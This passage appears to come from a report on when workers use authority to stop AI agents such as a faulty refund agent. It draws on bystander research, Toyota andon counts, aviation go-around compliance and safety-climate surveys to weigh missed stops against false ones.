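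Delay matters too, because an agent can do a lot of damage while people wait for one another. In Campos-Mercade's *The Volunteer's Dilemma Explains the Bystander Effect*, people helped at once when alone, but later and less often when others could also help. But the people who needed help got it sooner and more often in larger groups. Campos-Mercade explains this by assuming that some bystanders are altruistic and others selfish, so a larger group is more likely to include somebody who will act promptly.

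Small groups can be slow to act. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (2017) in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to make an investment that would benefit all of them. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but in roughly two-thirds of those, the volunteer came forward only at the very end. An agent that issues a refund every few seconds could make dozens of errors in that time.

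The test closest to ordinary work casts doubt on whether group size matters there. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 people through an online labour market to check user comments for hate speech, and asked each worker to do a second batch after the first. In the main version, everyone in a team earned a bonus of €0.90 if at least one member agreed. Between 51% and 55% agreed, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members, compared with 68% of workers whose bonus depended only on their own decision. Being in a team therefore made people less willing to do the second batch, but increasing the team's size did not reduce their willingness further.

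Hillenbrand and colleagues suspect that the purpose of the work made the difference. In a further experiment with 338 people, they told some workers that nobody would use the second batch. Of these, 72% volunteered in teams of 3 and 55% in teams of 30. When the work did have a use, the figures were 73% and 64%, a difference that could be due to chance. But the two gaps, 17 and 9 percentage points, are not far apart, and the sample was small, so the explanation remains tentative.

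In all these experiments, people knew that the group needed a volunteer, so there was no risk of a false alarm. But a call handler may be unsure whether anything is wrong and may face a penalty for a false stop. The experiments are therefore better evidence about waiting for others to act than about the fear of being wrong.

### Bystanders outside the laboratory

The bystander effect is the finding that a person is less likely to help in an emergency when other people are present. Psychologists began to study it after the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. Newspapers reported that almost 40 neighbours had watched and done nothing, though later research found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses. In an experiment by Darley and Latané (1968), each group had only one real participant, and the others were working with the researchers. The experiment could therefore measure how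 readily one person helped, but not how often a whole group would fail to help.

An IRMI commentary on stop-work authority for the construction industry cites an experiment in which 70% of lone witnesses helped a woman in distress, against about 40% when others were present. If three people each had a 40% chance of helping and decided independently, there would be a 78% chance that at least one helped, slightly higher than with a lone witness.

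In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined street-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and nearly four stepped in, for instance by calming an aggressor or pulling people apart. Each additional bystander raised the odds of an intervention by about 10%.

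The researchers counted even a calming gesture as an intervention. Many of the bystanders may have been drinking, since the cameras covered nightlife districts. Earlier studies that relied on police files or observers in bars found lower rates of intervention, from 11% to 74%. Philpot and colleagues argue that those methods miss much of what happens in chaotic scenes. Their study can't show that adding bystanders causes more help.

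People are quicker to act in a street fight than on a faulty refund agent because everyone nearby can see the fight and whether anybody has stepped in. Call handlers wear headsets and look at separate accounts, so they may not know whether a colleague has already pressed stop. However, a reanalysis by Stalder (2008), which Philpot and colleagues cite, found that larger groups were more likely to provide help even when their members were apart, as long as they knew of one another.

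### When one mistaken person can stop everything

If having more people makes a needed stop more likely, it also makes an unneeded one more likely. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the general problem. Several people can each take some action alone, all of them want what is best for everyone, and each makes an independent estimate of whether the action would do good. If the action is in fact harmful, most may judge it correctly, but it takes only one person who overestimates its value to go ahead. With N people who each have a probability e of making that mistake, the chance that at least one does so is

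1 − (1 − e)^N

In one of the paper's examples, each person has about a 16% chance of mistaking a harmful action for a good one. With four people, the chance that at least one of them acts is already about half. The group errs because its most optimistic member decides for everyone, even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased.

The same mathematics applies when one person can block something that others want to continue. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Each person who can stop an agent has a similar veto over its work. If 50 people hold stop authority and each has a 1% chance of making a false stop in a given week, the chance of at least one false stop that week is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%. The employer should expect about 26 false stops a year.

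The harm from 26 false stops depends on what each one does. If a false stop delays one customer's refund by two minutes, few people will notice. But Perez points out that a rider who presses an escalator's stop button without cause can injure the people on it. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse is milder when people can undo an action, though they warn of wasted effort and of harm when people who disagree keep undoing each other's actions. For example, one handler might keep stopping a refund agent while another keeps restarting it.

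They consider having people talk before anyone acts, which suits scientists deciding whether to publish a dangerous result better than a handler watching an agent pay out money. They also consider having each person demand stronger evidence as the group grows, and imagine that their own judgment is decisive because everyone else considered the same question and chose not to act.

A call handler should be wary of that advice. It makes sense when colleagues have seen similar evidence, because their restraint then suggests that the evidence is weak. But if the other 49 handlers have been looking at different accounts, they may have held back only because they saw nothing unusual. In that case, their inaction is weak evidence about the double refund on this handler's screen.

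How much the curse matters is also disputed. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply to Bostrom and colleagues, argues that acting without general consent has mostly been beneficial. It notes that they concede the historical record does not clearly support a rule of conformity. For stop authority, the importance of the curse depends less on history than on how much harm a false stop does compared with a missed one.

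### When spreading the authority pays

A single calculation can combine the costs and benefits. Suppose a serious fault arises in one week out of twenty. Each person with stop authority has a 10% chance of seeing it and, if they do, a 50% chance of stopping the agent. A single holder then stops the agent in 5% of faults. With fifty holders, at least one stops it in 92% of faults, if they see faults and decide independently.

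If an unchecked fault costs £5,000 and a stop costs £50, as before, moving from 1 holder to 50 saves about £216 a week in prevented harm. The extra false stops cost about £25 a week, so spreading the authority is worthwhile on these assumptions. If each stop cost £1,000, however, the false stops would cost £490 a week and the saving would fall to about £175. Spreading the authority breaks even when a stop costs about £400.

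Waiting for others would reduce the benefit but might not cancel it. If only 20% of those who saw a fault acted, the group of 50 would still catch 64% of faults. The larger gain comes from the number of accounts that 50 people see between them.

That gain shrinks if everybody sees the same thing. Suppose a monitoring program sends one alert about the refund agent to 50 inboxes. Sending it to one named person might work as well or better, because the 50 recipients add no new information, each can assume that somebody else is dealing with it, and a mistaken alert may lead several of them to make the same false stop.

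A group's advantage also depends on how willing its members would be to act alone, which Campos-Mercade examines in *When are groups less moral than individuals?* (2020). If 95% of people would stop a faulty agent when they alone were responsible, adding colleagues can raise the chance of a stop only slightly and may make everyone complacent. If only 10% would, at least one of ten people deciding independently would stop the agent 65% of the time.

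The case for giving many people the authority to stop an agent is therefore strongest when only a few people at a time can see a fault and a stop is narrow and easy to reverse. It is weakest when stopping is expensive or dangerous, as in a process plant, or when most of those with the authority lack the expertise to recognise a fault.

### What the models leave out

These models assume that a person notices a possible fault, estimates how likely it is and weighs the consequences of stopping. Much of what keeps people from stopping work is not part of that calculation. According to IRMI, a construction worker who has done a risky task many times without injury may come to see it as normal. A handler could get used to small refund errors in the same way. The handler would then no longer see the errors as a reason to stop, even though the personal consequences of stopping had not changed.

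Loyalty can make it harder for workers to stop an agent, even when they are right to do so. IRMI notes that workers may not want to alienate a colleague or challenge someone with more experience. In the decision rule, r applies only when the worker is wrong, but a handler who halts an agent that a well-liked team leader set up may face a social penalty even when the fault is real. A promise not to punish false stops would not remove that penalty. Surveys can separately measure how much workers fear formal retaliation.

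Other people's behaviour also affects what a worker believes and feels obliged to do. If nobody else looks worried, a handler may conclude that the refunds are correct, and colleagues may conclude the same from the handler's silence. The volunteer's dilemma cannot account for these inferences, because everyone in it already knows that something is wrong.

Hillenbrand and colleagues found that workers were more likely to volunteer if they thought somebody else on the team would, whereas the dilemma predicts that they would leave it to that colleague. They suggest that people did not want to seem selfish or lazy. However, the study did not manipulate these expectations, so it cannot show that they caused the difference. If the same holds for stopping agents, a workplace where people see colleagues press the button may get more stops, even though each person has more reason to leave it to others.

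The models also allow only two choices, to stop or to do nothing. IRMI's commentary describes a construction safety manager who credited stop-work authority with improving safety but could not recall work ever stopping. Workers had told the manager about safety conversations with one another. Talking to a colleague may fix a mistake before anyone needs to stop the job. A handler can't correct a refund agent this way unless its design allows it, so the handler's only choices may be to stop it or let it run.

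The handler may not notice the double refund. Perez observes that people become less vigilant when they monitor a process that rarely needs them, and that they tend to defer to a machine even when it is wrong. A handler who mistakes the second refund for a routine entry doesn't weigh the downsides of stopping the agent, so reducing them makes no difference.

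## Counts of stops in factories, aviation, hospitals and other workplaces

Few workplaces outside aviation count the occasions that warranted a stop, so it is usually unknown how often people stop work when they should. Even the number of stops can be uncertain, as it is in the best-known counts, which come from car factories.

### Andon pulls at Toyota and Ford

In the BBC News report *The triumph of lean production*, Schifferes (2007) describes a worker at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, who pulled the andon cord because of a badly fitted seatbelt part. The report is the source of the comparison between 2,000 pulls a week at that plant and two a week at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. Schifferes doesn't say where the figures came from, what period they cover or how many vehicles each plant built.

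Miller's *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day* gives a much higher, second-hand figure for Georgetown. It cites Toyota's virtual tour of the plant for an average of 5,000 pulls a day, when the plant was building 2,000 vehicles a day. The plant's capacity gives a rough idea of the output behind the BBC's figure. Industry Today's *Power to the People* puts capacity at 500,000 vehicles a year after 15 years of operation, with more than 7,000 employees. That is about 10,000 vehicles a week, which matches Miller's 2,000 a day.

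| | Schifferes | Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls at Georgetown | 2,000 a week | 5,000 a day |
| Vehicles built | About 10,000 a week | 2,000 a day |
| Pulls per vehicle | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Pulls per thousand employees a year | About 14,000 | About 180,000 |

The last row assumes 7,000 employees and 50 five-day weeks. Many employees don't work on the line, so the rate among those with a cord to pull must be higher.

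The two figures differ by a factor of about 12. Output was similar in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. The figures may come from different years, since the only date on Miller's post is that of an update in May 2017. But that would explain the difference only if workers had changed their habits enormously at a plant already famous for using the cord.

A difference in definition is more likely. The tour describes workers pulling the cord when they fall behind, run short of parts, find a defect or need other help, and most of these pulls don't stop the line. Schifferes describes a pull as stopping it. If both figures were right and the BBC's counted only stops, about 8% of pulls stopped the line. Alternatively, the BBC's figure might cover only part of the plant. Neither explanation has direct support, so the number of pulls per vehicle is uncertain by roughly a factor of ten.

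An eyewitness account fits the figure of 5,000 pulls a day better than 2,000 a week. With two eight-hour shifts a day, the higher figure means one pull every 12 seconds somewhere in the plant, and the lower means one every two and a half minutes. A visitor to a Toyota plant in Japan, writing in Lean Blog (2012), saw workers pulling cords almost constantly while the line stopped only once. The Japanese plant had about one team leader for every eight workers, enough to answer frequent calls.

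Even 5,000 pulls a day is small relative to the amount of work done. At the 55-second pace that Miller gives for Georgetown, a worker repeats a task about 520 times in an eight-hour shift. Even if only a third of the plant's 7,000 employees worked on the line, they would have pulled the cord about once every 240 repetitions.

Ford's two pulls a week is low on any of these definitions. If Dearborn had built only a tenth as many vehicles as Georgetown, its workers would still have pulled the cord only a hundredth as often per vehicle, even with the BBC's lower figure for Toyota. But the plants may have counted different things. In a comment on Lean Blog's *Toyota Andon Cords and Buttons*, a former Ford employee describes a system in use since 2009, with a white button to call a team leader and a red one to stop the line if the leader can't solve the problem. A count of red-button presses at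 such a plant would not be comparable with a count of every pull at Toyota. The comment is about a later period, so it doesn't show what Dearborn counted in 2007.

Schifferes attributes Ford's low figure to generations of mistrust between workers and managers. In Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2*, Jeffrey Liker, who has written several books on Toyota, agrees but adds a more specific cause. Ford had worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before the plant opened, and had created team leaders who were free to respond when workers pulled the cord. Its finance department then decided to compare Dearborn with a sister plant that built the same trucks without such leaders, and warned that it would abolish the role unless it proved its value. Ford later abolished the role, according to Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, "Keep the Line Running" Is Still the Message*, though it is unclear whether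 this happened before or after the BBC's count.

Workers may avoid pulling a cord because they fear blame or doubt that anyone will come, and the Ford figure doesn't show how much each reason matters. Liker believes Dearborn's approach would have worked with more time, but accepts that this can't be proved.

### Go-arounds from unstable approaches

*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a study for the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, reports that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that pilots go around from about 3% of these. Of 10,000 approaches, about 400 would be unstable, and pilots would go around from about 12 of these and continue to land from the other 388.

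The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG)* (2022) found the same 3% go-around rate for unstable approaches in American data from 2015 to 2018. The rate rose to 16% for approaches that were "egregious", meaning severely unstable, but pilots still continued about five in six of these.

A simple count of go-arounds would not have shown this. The team found that pilots initiated about 70% of go-arounds, and only a third of those were because of an unstable approach. Air traffic controllers ordered the other 30% or so, most often because another aircraft was on the runway. Less than a quarter of all go-arounds therefore involved the rule about unstable approaches. An airline's total might rise just because it was flying to busier airports.

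Blajev and Curtis estimate that a decision to go around could prevent about half of all aviation accidents, although they acknowledge that the underlying studies are somewhat subjective. Few managers know how often their pilots comply with go-around policy. Blajev and Curtis surveyed 128 airline managers responsible for that policy or for the quality of daily flight operations. Only 27% estimated the industry's compliance rate, and their average guess was 20%. For their own airlines, the managers who gave a figure from flight data reported an average of 44%.

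Some of those airlines may really have done better than the industry. But 91% of the managers worked for a company that analysed its flight data, and only about half of these could give a compliance rate from it. Evidently an employer can record every missed stop without anyone in charge knowing the total. The respondents were probably more interested in the subject than most managers, since fewer than one in five visitors to the survey's website completed the survey.

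### Why pilots continue

For the same project, the research firm Presage surveyed 2,340 pilots about a recent unstable approach. Some had gone around on one unstable approach and continued to land on another in the previous five years. The researchers randomly assigned these pilots to describe one kind of event or the other, so that differences in the answers would reflect the situations rather than the kinds of pilot.

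| | Pilots recalling a go-around | Pilots recalling a landing |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the instability as risky or unmanageable (1–6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Expected the company to support a go-around (1–6) | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| Said their company reprimands pilots for going around | 7% | 4% |
| Influence of the aircraft's instability on the decision (1–4) | 2.98 | 1.57 |
| Influence of experience (1–4) | 2.61 | 2.68 |
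| Influence of pressure from peers to land (1–4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Influence of company pressure to land (1–4) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Felt afterwards that the decision was wrong (1–6) | 1.43 | 4.15 |

Few pilots in either group thought their company would punish a go-around, and most expected it to support one. The groups differed far more in how dangerous the approach had seemed. Pilots who landed thought the approach was probably manageable, and they relied heavily on their own experience and their confidence in the crew. The penalty for a false stop, part of the earlier decision rule, was not the main thing that deterred them from going around.

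Pilots' experience would usually have supported that view. Those who landed mostly described the landing as normal and seldom reported a hard touchdown or reduced control on the runway. Each uneventful landing gives a pilot another reason to continue next time. Blajev and Curtis call this the "normalization of deviance", in which breaking the rules gradually becomes accepted practice.

Colleagues also mattered. Of the pilots who went around, 56% remembered somebody prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who landed. Fewer than half of those who landed had discussed a go-around. Pilots who landed were also more likely to feel pressure from the crew to land, or to feel inhibited by the authority structure in the cockpit. A promise from management would not necessarily change what a first officer is willing to say to a captain.

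The survey relies on pilots' memories. A pilot who landed safely may remember the approach as less risky than it seemed at the time. But many pilots who landed came to think that they had made the wrong decision, and regret could make them remember the approach as riskier than it seemed. The survey also recruited pilots through airlines, pilot associations and social media, so its participants may have been unusually interested in safety.

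### When is a go-around really warranted?

The 3% figure depends on rules that many pilots consider unrealistic. In a separate experiment within the survey, pilots said that an aircraft should be on its flight path by about 800 feet, but that they could correct its speed or rate of descent as late as about 500 feet. The Flight Safety Foundation's guidelines require a stable approach by 1,000 feet when pilots fly by instruments in poor visibility. A pilot who is slightly too fast and corrects this at 600 feet in such conditions breaks the rule, perhaps with little danger.

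The definition of an unstable approach varies. Most airline policies require a go-around if the aircraft breaches any limit. Blajev and Curtis note that a US government data programme counts an approach as unstable only if there are more than two breaches, while many airlines set their own monitoring to report only cases with more than one. An airline can therefore change its compliance rate by changing this setting, even if its pilots behave the same way.

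A go-around also has risks. Flight crews reported that about one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as the aircraft exceeding a performance limit. An approach that is only slightly outside the rules may therefore be safer to continue. A narrower rule would raise the compliance rate, but probably not to a high level. Suppose that only a quarter of the 400 unstable approaches warranted a go-around, and that all 12 go-arounds came from that quarter. Pilots would still have continued 88 of the 100 approaches they should have broken off.

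Blajev and Curtis proposed separating the aim of a stable approach from the point at which a pilot must go around. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a presentation published by the United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization, gives the heights. Under the proposal, the aircraft "should be" stable at 500 feet but "must be" stable at 300 feet. At 300 feet, the crew would call out either that it is stable or that they are going around.

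### Do no-fault policies help?

Many airlines have a no-fault go-around policy, under which they promise not to penalise a pilot for breaking off a landing. AIN's *No Harm, No Foul, Just Go-around* (2018) calls such policies a solid defence, but observes that approach and landing accidents continue at an alarming rate. There might be more accidents without the policies, so this doesn't show that they fail. To measure their effect, researchers would need to compare compliance before and after airlines adopted them, preferably alongside airlines that did not.

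The survey of pilots gives some reason to expect that a promise not to reprimand pilots for going around would have a small effect. If only about one pilot in twenty thinks the company reprimands people for it, the promise removes a penalty that few expect. It doesn't make the approach seem any more dangerous or make it easier to challenge a captain.

Pilots also face few consequences for continuing. Fewer than half of those who described such a landing said their company reprimands pilots for unstable approaches, and 37% of the managers did not agree that they debrief every crew that breaks the go-around rules. Blajev and Curtis recommend that airlines set a target for compliance and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. They also recommend automatic warnings where an airline can install them, because an alarm leaves less to the pilots' judgement.

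According to the ICAO presentation, between June 2013 and May 2015 one airline made pilots more aware of the problem, set compliance targets and investigated every unstable approach that continued to a landing. Blajev and Curtis also heard from a couple of airlines that claimed compliance rates close to 100%. These claims are weak evidence because they were made off the record, but they suggest that human behaviour may not limit compliance to 3%.

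The Commercial Aviation Safety Team likewise found that compliance varied greatly between American airlines. It could not say whether training, culture or something else was responsible, and called for more research. Any high-compliance airlines with a no-fault policy may also have better training, stricter monitoring and captains who welcome a challenge, so simply comparing airlines would not isolate the policy's effect.

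### Hospital calls

Many hospitals have a rapid response team, a group of specialists whom nurses should call when a patient's vital signs cross certain limits. Hospitals can measure some missed calls in much the same way as airlines, because the patient's chart shows a dangerous fall in blood pressure even if nobody calls the team. Reviewers can therefore count the occasions that warranted a call and calculate the share on which a nurse made one.

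In England, Martha's Rule gives patients, families and staff a way to request an urgent review by a different team if they fear that a patient is getting worse. Hospitals can count these requests, but they have no record of relatives who were worried and said nothing. The number of requests per thousand admissions could therefore rise because more patients are deteriorating or because more families know about the scheme.

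Since March 2014, staff, patients, families and visitors at St. Paul's Hospital in Saskatoon, Canada, have been able to report a safety concern by phone at any hour. Managers must respond according to the seriousness of the concern, and only the chair of the health region's board can close the most serious cases. Maura Davies, the region's chief executive, wrote in a comment on Lean Blog's article about andon buttons that reporting had already more than doubled.

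The hospital is unlikely to have suddenly become twice as dangerous, so the new system probably brought out concerns that people had kept to themselves. But Davies gives no number of reports and no independent measure of harm. The figure also covers reports of concern rather than halts to treatment, and it comes from the person in charge of the scheme.

### Swedish safety representatives

In Sweden, by contrast, it is easier to estimate how many people can stop work than how often they do. The Swedish Work Environment Authority (Arbetsmiljöverket) put the number of safety representatives at 95,977, using mostly 2023 figures, in its report *Återrapportering av regeringsuppdraget om att fler ska vilja engagera sig som skyddsombud* (2024). It added up figures for the three main union confederations, and the largest figure came from a newspaper's survey of individual unions. The authority kept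 its own register until 2008, but between 40% and 45% of the entries changed each year, and unions often failed to report that a representative had left.

Calculating a rate of stops per thousand representatives also requires a count of stops. Official records can easily miss some, because employers have to call the authority only about stops they dispute. If the authority handled 96 disputed stops in a year, the recorded rate would be one per thousand representatives, but the true rate would be ten per thousand if employers accepted nine stops for every one they disputed.

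The official figure could then fall for a good reason, such as employers accepting more stops without a dispute, or because representatives had become afraid to use their power. An AI agent's log could avoid this ambiguity by recording every stop, including those that a supervisor accepts at once.

In focus groups for the authority, members of the largest confederation, LO, said that people may see representatives as troublemakers, and that workers in insecure jobs may fear losing them if they take on the role. A rate of stops per representative leaves out workers who turn down the role for these reasons, because they never had the power to stop work. Surveys by a Swedish magazine found that the number of representatives in LO's unions fell from 64,400 in 2012 to 54,500 in 2020. That fall could have reduced the number of stops even if the remaining representatives were as willing to act as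 before.

None of these rates is directly comparable with Georgetown's. Even the lower Georgetown estimate, 14,000 pulls per thousand employees a year, would be far too high for Swedish stops. A Toyota worker pulls the cord for a missing part and usually gets help within seconds, whereas a Swedish representative halts work because of a serious danger to life or health. Before comparing its own agent's figures with either, an employer would need to decide whether pressing the button calls for help or stops the agent.

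### What a low or high count means

Miller reports that Taiichi Ohno, one of the creators of Toyota's production system, said a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad. The count alone can't show which, because workers may have few problems to report, may fear a supervisor's reaction, or may have learned that nobody comes to help. Lean Blog quotes an employee at Hino, a truck maker then under Toyota's control, who wrote in 2019 that team leaders were rarely free to help because they were usually filling in for absent workers.

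Poor recording can also produce a low count. If a call handler notices a fault in the refund agent and rings a supervisor, who then pauses the agent, the log may record the stop as the supervisor's. Frontline staff would then appear never to have stopped the agent.

A separate measure of faults helps distinguish these cases. Car makers use the direct run rate, the share of vehicles that need no repair at the end of assembly. Few andon pulls and a high direct run rate would suggest the process is working well. If pulls are rare but many vehicles need repairs, workers are probably letting faults pass or cannot see them from where they stand.

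For the refund agent, an employer could check a random sample of cases in which nobody intervened. Suppose the agent handles 20,000 refunds a month and staff correctly stop it twice. Reviewers check 500 of the other cases and find 5 with an error that a handler could have seen. That suggests about 200 such errors in the month, so if each warranted its own stop, staff stopped the agent about 1% of the times they should have. Because the sample contained only 5 errors, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 65 to 460. Even so, the low number of stops clearly doesn't mean the agent is working well.

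Accident records are a poor substitute for such a sample. Perez found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 AI incidents, but incident databases may omit faults that someone stopped before they did harm. The sample of refunds, by contrast, includes days when nothing seemed to go wrong.

Requiring an answer every time also makes silence informative. Blajev and Curtis distinguish passive calls, which a pilot makes only after noticing a problem, from active calls, which the crew makes on every approach. If nobody makes a passive call, the approach may be fine, or the pilot may have missed a problem or been afraid to speak. But if a pilot has to say "stable" or "not stable" at 500 feet, silence shows that something has gone wrong. A company could ask a handler to mark a few of the agent's refunds each day as right or wrong, though handlers who are asked too often may start to click "right" without looking.

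A high count is also ambiguous. Toyota was efficient despite its many pulls. Schifferes reports that it needed 29 hours of labour to build an average car in 2006, compared with 33 at General Motors. But frequent pulls can also mean that a process keeps failing in the same way. If staff stop the refund agent 40 times in a month and 38 of those stops concern the same currency error, the staff are doing their job, but the people responsible for repairing the agent are failing to fix the error.

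## Surveys and legal records on retaliation and safety climate

Counts of stops rarely explain why workers let a problem continue, so researchers also ask them. Workers in a widely cited survey mentioned fear of retaliation less often than the belief that the other person would get angry or that stepping in would make no difference.

### The survey behind a claim about retaliation

*Stop-work authority*, an article for employers in the American trade magazine *Safety+Health*, says that many employees fear retaliation if they stop work. Its evidence is a poll of 2,600 workers by the RAD Group, a Texas consulting firm. Nearly all the workers had a stop-work policy, yet more than 60% reportedly said they would not speak up about something unsafe. Michael Allen, the firm's director of training, told the magazine that workers feared retribution.

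The original results differ on both points. The firm ran the survey online in 2010, in 14 countries and ten languages. Two-thirds of respondents worked in oil and gas services, and they ranged from roustabouts, who do manual work on drilling rigs, to chief operating officers. Ragain, Ragain and colleagues (2011) reported in *Study* that respondents saw an average of three unsafe acts a week and intervened in 1.2 of them, or 39%. The survey did not find that most workers never intervene. The magazine's figure is evidently the other 61%, a share of unsafe acts that it presents as a share of workers.

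The survey also asked respondents why they usually chose not to intervene when they saw someone doing something unsafe. According to EHS Today's *A Study of Safety Intervention* (2011), 24.6% said the other person would become defensive or angry, and 19.8% said intervening would make no difference. Ragain and colleagues give slightly different figures for the same survey, 25.3% and 19.3%.

In a press release, The RAD Group concluded that employees do not stay silent because of pressure from the company, supervisors or peers. The published figures don't justify such a firm conclusion, because the two main reasons make up only about 44% of the answers and neither article breaks down the rest. Fear of punishment could have come third, although no other reason can have exceeded about 20% if these two were the most common. The question was also about "someone doing something that is unsafe", which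 suggests a colleague rather than a manager who has ordered the work.

The firm concluded from the survey that workers need training in how to intervene. It sells training, which is a reason to be cautious about its interpretation, though not necessarily about its figures.

Ron Ragain, who co-wrote the survey, later emphasised other causes. In a talk reported in *Recognizing inhibiting forces can help employees intervene in unsafe acts* (Maldonado, 2014), he listed production pressure, deference to authority, the bystander effect and the urge to finish a task before dealing with anything else, and described these as hardwired. If people are unaware of them, a survey that asks for reasons will miss them. For example, a call handler who finishes a call before stopping the refund agent may sincerely give another explanation for the delay.

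### Fear and futility

Futility, the belief that nothing will change, can keep workers silent even if nobody would punish them. The RAD Group's respondents had some reason to believe this. They reported that the unsafe act continued after about one in five interventions, and that people later returned to it after 52% of interventions. They also said the other person reacted defensively to 27% of interventions and angrily to 16%.

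The survey report infers that workers stay silent because their own earlier attempts failed. But the survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether the failed attempts came before the silence. Some respondents may have heard about a colleague's bad experience, and others may never have tried.

The earlier decision rule, with b as the gain from a correct stop, c as the trouble of stopping and r as the penalty for a false stop, shows why the distinction matters. Suppose that a correct stop leads to a lasting repair only with probability s, and that the handler gains nothing otherwise. The expected gain from a correct stop falls from b to s × b, and the rule becomes

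stop when p > (c + r) ÷ (s × b + r)

With b at 10 and c at 1, as before, the handler needs to be this sure that something is wrong:

| Chance that a correct stop leads to a repair | No penalty for a false stop (r = 0) | Penalty for a false stop (r = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 55% |
| 48%, the share of interventions with a lasting effect in the RAD Group's survey | 21% | 74% |
| 20% | 50% | 92% |

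A promise not to punish false stops moves the handler from the right-hand column to the middle one. If repairs are rare, the handler still waits until a fault is 50% likely. If the chance of a repair is below 10%, stopping is never worth the trouble, even for a handler who is certain of the fault and has nothing to fear.

Another survey suggests that many workers might not report near misses even if they felt safe speaking up. *Why Workers Stay Silent About Safety Risks at Work*, an article on a vendor's blog, reports that one in four blue-collar workers had seen a near miss in the past year and not reported it. The figure was 51% among workers who felt unsafe speaking up and 20% among those who felt safe. If those two groups cover everyone, about 16% of the workers felt unsafe, and they make up only a third of those who didn't report a near miss. Even if fear caused the whole difference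 between the groups, removing it would reduce the share who didn't report from 25% to 20%.

An AI agent cannot take offence at being stopped, although the team leader who introduced it might. Futility could be a bigger problem, because an agent with a faulty instruction will probably repeat the error after every restart until someone corrects the instruction. A handler who has stopped the same double refund three times has good reason to doubt that a fourth stop will help.

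Workers may also misjudge why a problem persists. In the RAD Group's survey, 82% said other people usually act unsafely because they don't want to make the extra effort, but only 8% said this of themselves. The most common explanation for their own unsafe acts, given by 59%, was that they hadn't realised the act was unsafe. Call handlers could make a similar mistake by assuming that the IT department has ignored a fault when nobody has reported it.

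### What Norwegian offshore workers report

Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, has surveyed workers every other year since 2001. In October and November 2025, 6,349 people completed its latest survey, equivalent to 25.7% of the estimated hours worked (Havtil, 2026). They rated 39 statements about safety and health on a five-point scale from full agreement to full disagreement.

Havtil's *Risikonivå i norsk petroleumsvirksomhet* (2026) gives the full results, which can be compared over 18 years. In the table below, averages run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), whether the survey worded the statement positively or negatively.

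| Statement | 2007 | 2017 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| My colleagues stop me if I work unsafely | 1.70 | 1.61 | 1.56 |
| My manager appreciates it when I point out safety matters | 1.57 | 1.65 | 1.67 |
| I find it uncomfortable to point out breaches of safety rules | 2.36 | 2.33 | 2.29 |
| Being too concerned with safety is a career disadvantage | 1.99 | 2.20 | 2.12 |
| I can influence safety at my workplace | 1.62 | 1.76 | 1.69 |
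| Management takes safety representatives' input seriously | 1.90 | 2.13 | 1.91 |
| In practice, production comes before safety | 2.61 | 2.70 | 2.42 |

The first statement comes closest to stop authority. Most respondents evidently expect colleagues to stop them, and their confidence has grown slightly. But none of the statements covers whether they stop anyone themselves. Respondents gave worse ratings on pointing out other people's breaches, which is closer to what stop authority would require of them.

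Statements about fear also score slightly worse here than those about futility. The statements about discomfort and careers average 2.29 and 2.12, compared with 1.69 for influence over safety and 1.91 for management's response to representatives. This only partly differs from the RAD Group's results, because discomfort at correcting a colleague need not involve retaliation.

It is hard to tell from an average how many people are afraid. The career statement would average 2.12 if nearly everyone mildly rejected it, or if 72% rejected it completely and 28% fully agreed. In the second case, more than a quarter of the workforce would think that too much concern for safety harms a career. An employer that wants to know whether staff are afraid to stop an agent should publish how many people chose each answer.

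Job losses may have contributed to the fear. Between 2013 and 2017, the share of respondents who had experienced downsizing or dismissals in the past year rose from 19% to 69%, and the score on the career statement worsened from 1.90 to 2.20. By 2025 that share had fallen to 24%, but the score had recovered only to 2.12. Fear may persist after the job cuts that caused it, although each survey questioned a different mix of people and much else changed in the industry.

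The survey also misses anyone who has left. For example, a worker dismissed in September for stopping a job would not have been offshore to answer the questionnaire in October.

### Contractors, new staff and union members

Havtil's results give only limited support to the idea that contractors are especially afraid because a client can decline to invite them back. Havtil combines five statements, including those about discomfort and careers, into a measure of how free people feel to speak about safety. In 2025, contractors' ratings on this measure did not differ significantly from those of the oil companies' own employees, nor did temporary staff's ratings differ significantly from permanent staff's. The only two-way comparison that showed a significant difference was between managers and the people they manage, with managers giving better ratings.

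Contractors did feel less secure in their jobs. About 18% had little confidence that they would have an equally good job in two years, compared with 11% of the oil companies' employees. They also reported more conflict between safety and production. They may feel free to speak despite these pressures, or some may be wary of criticising a client even in a questionnaire. Contractors were also somewhat underrepresented among the respondents. The result could differ in a country with weaker job protection.

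A recent major reorganisation made more difference. On the same measure, people who had been through one averaged 2.39, against 1.98 for those who had not. Staff may therefore be unusually reluctant to stop AI agents introduced during job cuts, particularly if managers have presented the agents as the reason for the cuts.

Evidence about new staff is weaker. Eric Bertolet, safety manager for a group of contractors, told SHRM, a human-resources association, that people fail to stop work because they are new to the job or the crew, feel intimidated, or hear colleagues say the work has always been done this way. This is one manager's experience. In Norway, the youngest respondents felt freest to speak, but age is a poor proxy for time in the job, and Havtil did not mark any age group as significantly different from most of the others on this measure.

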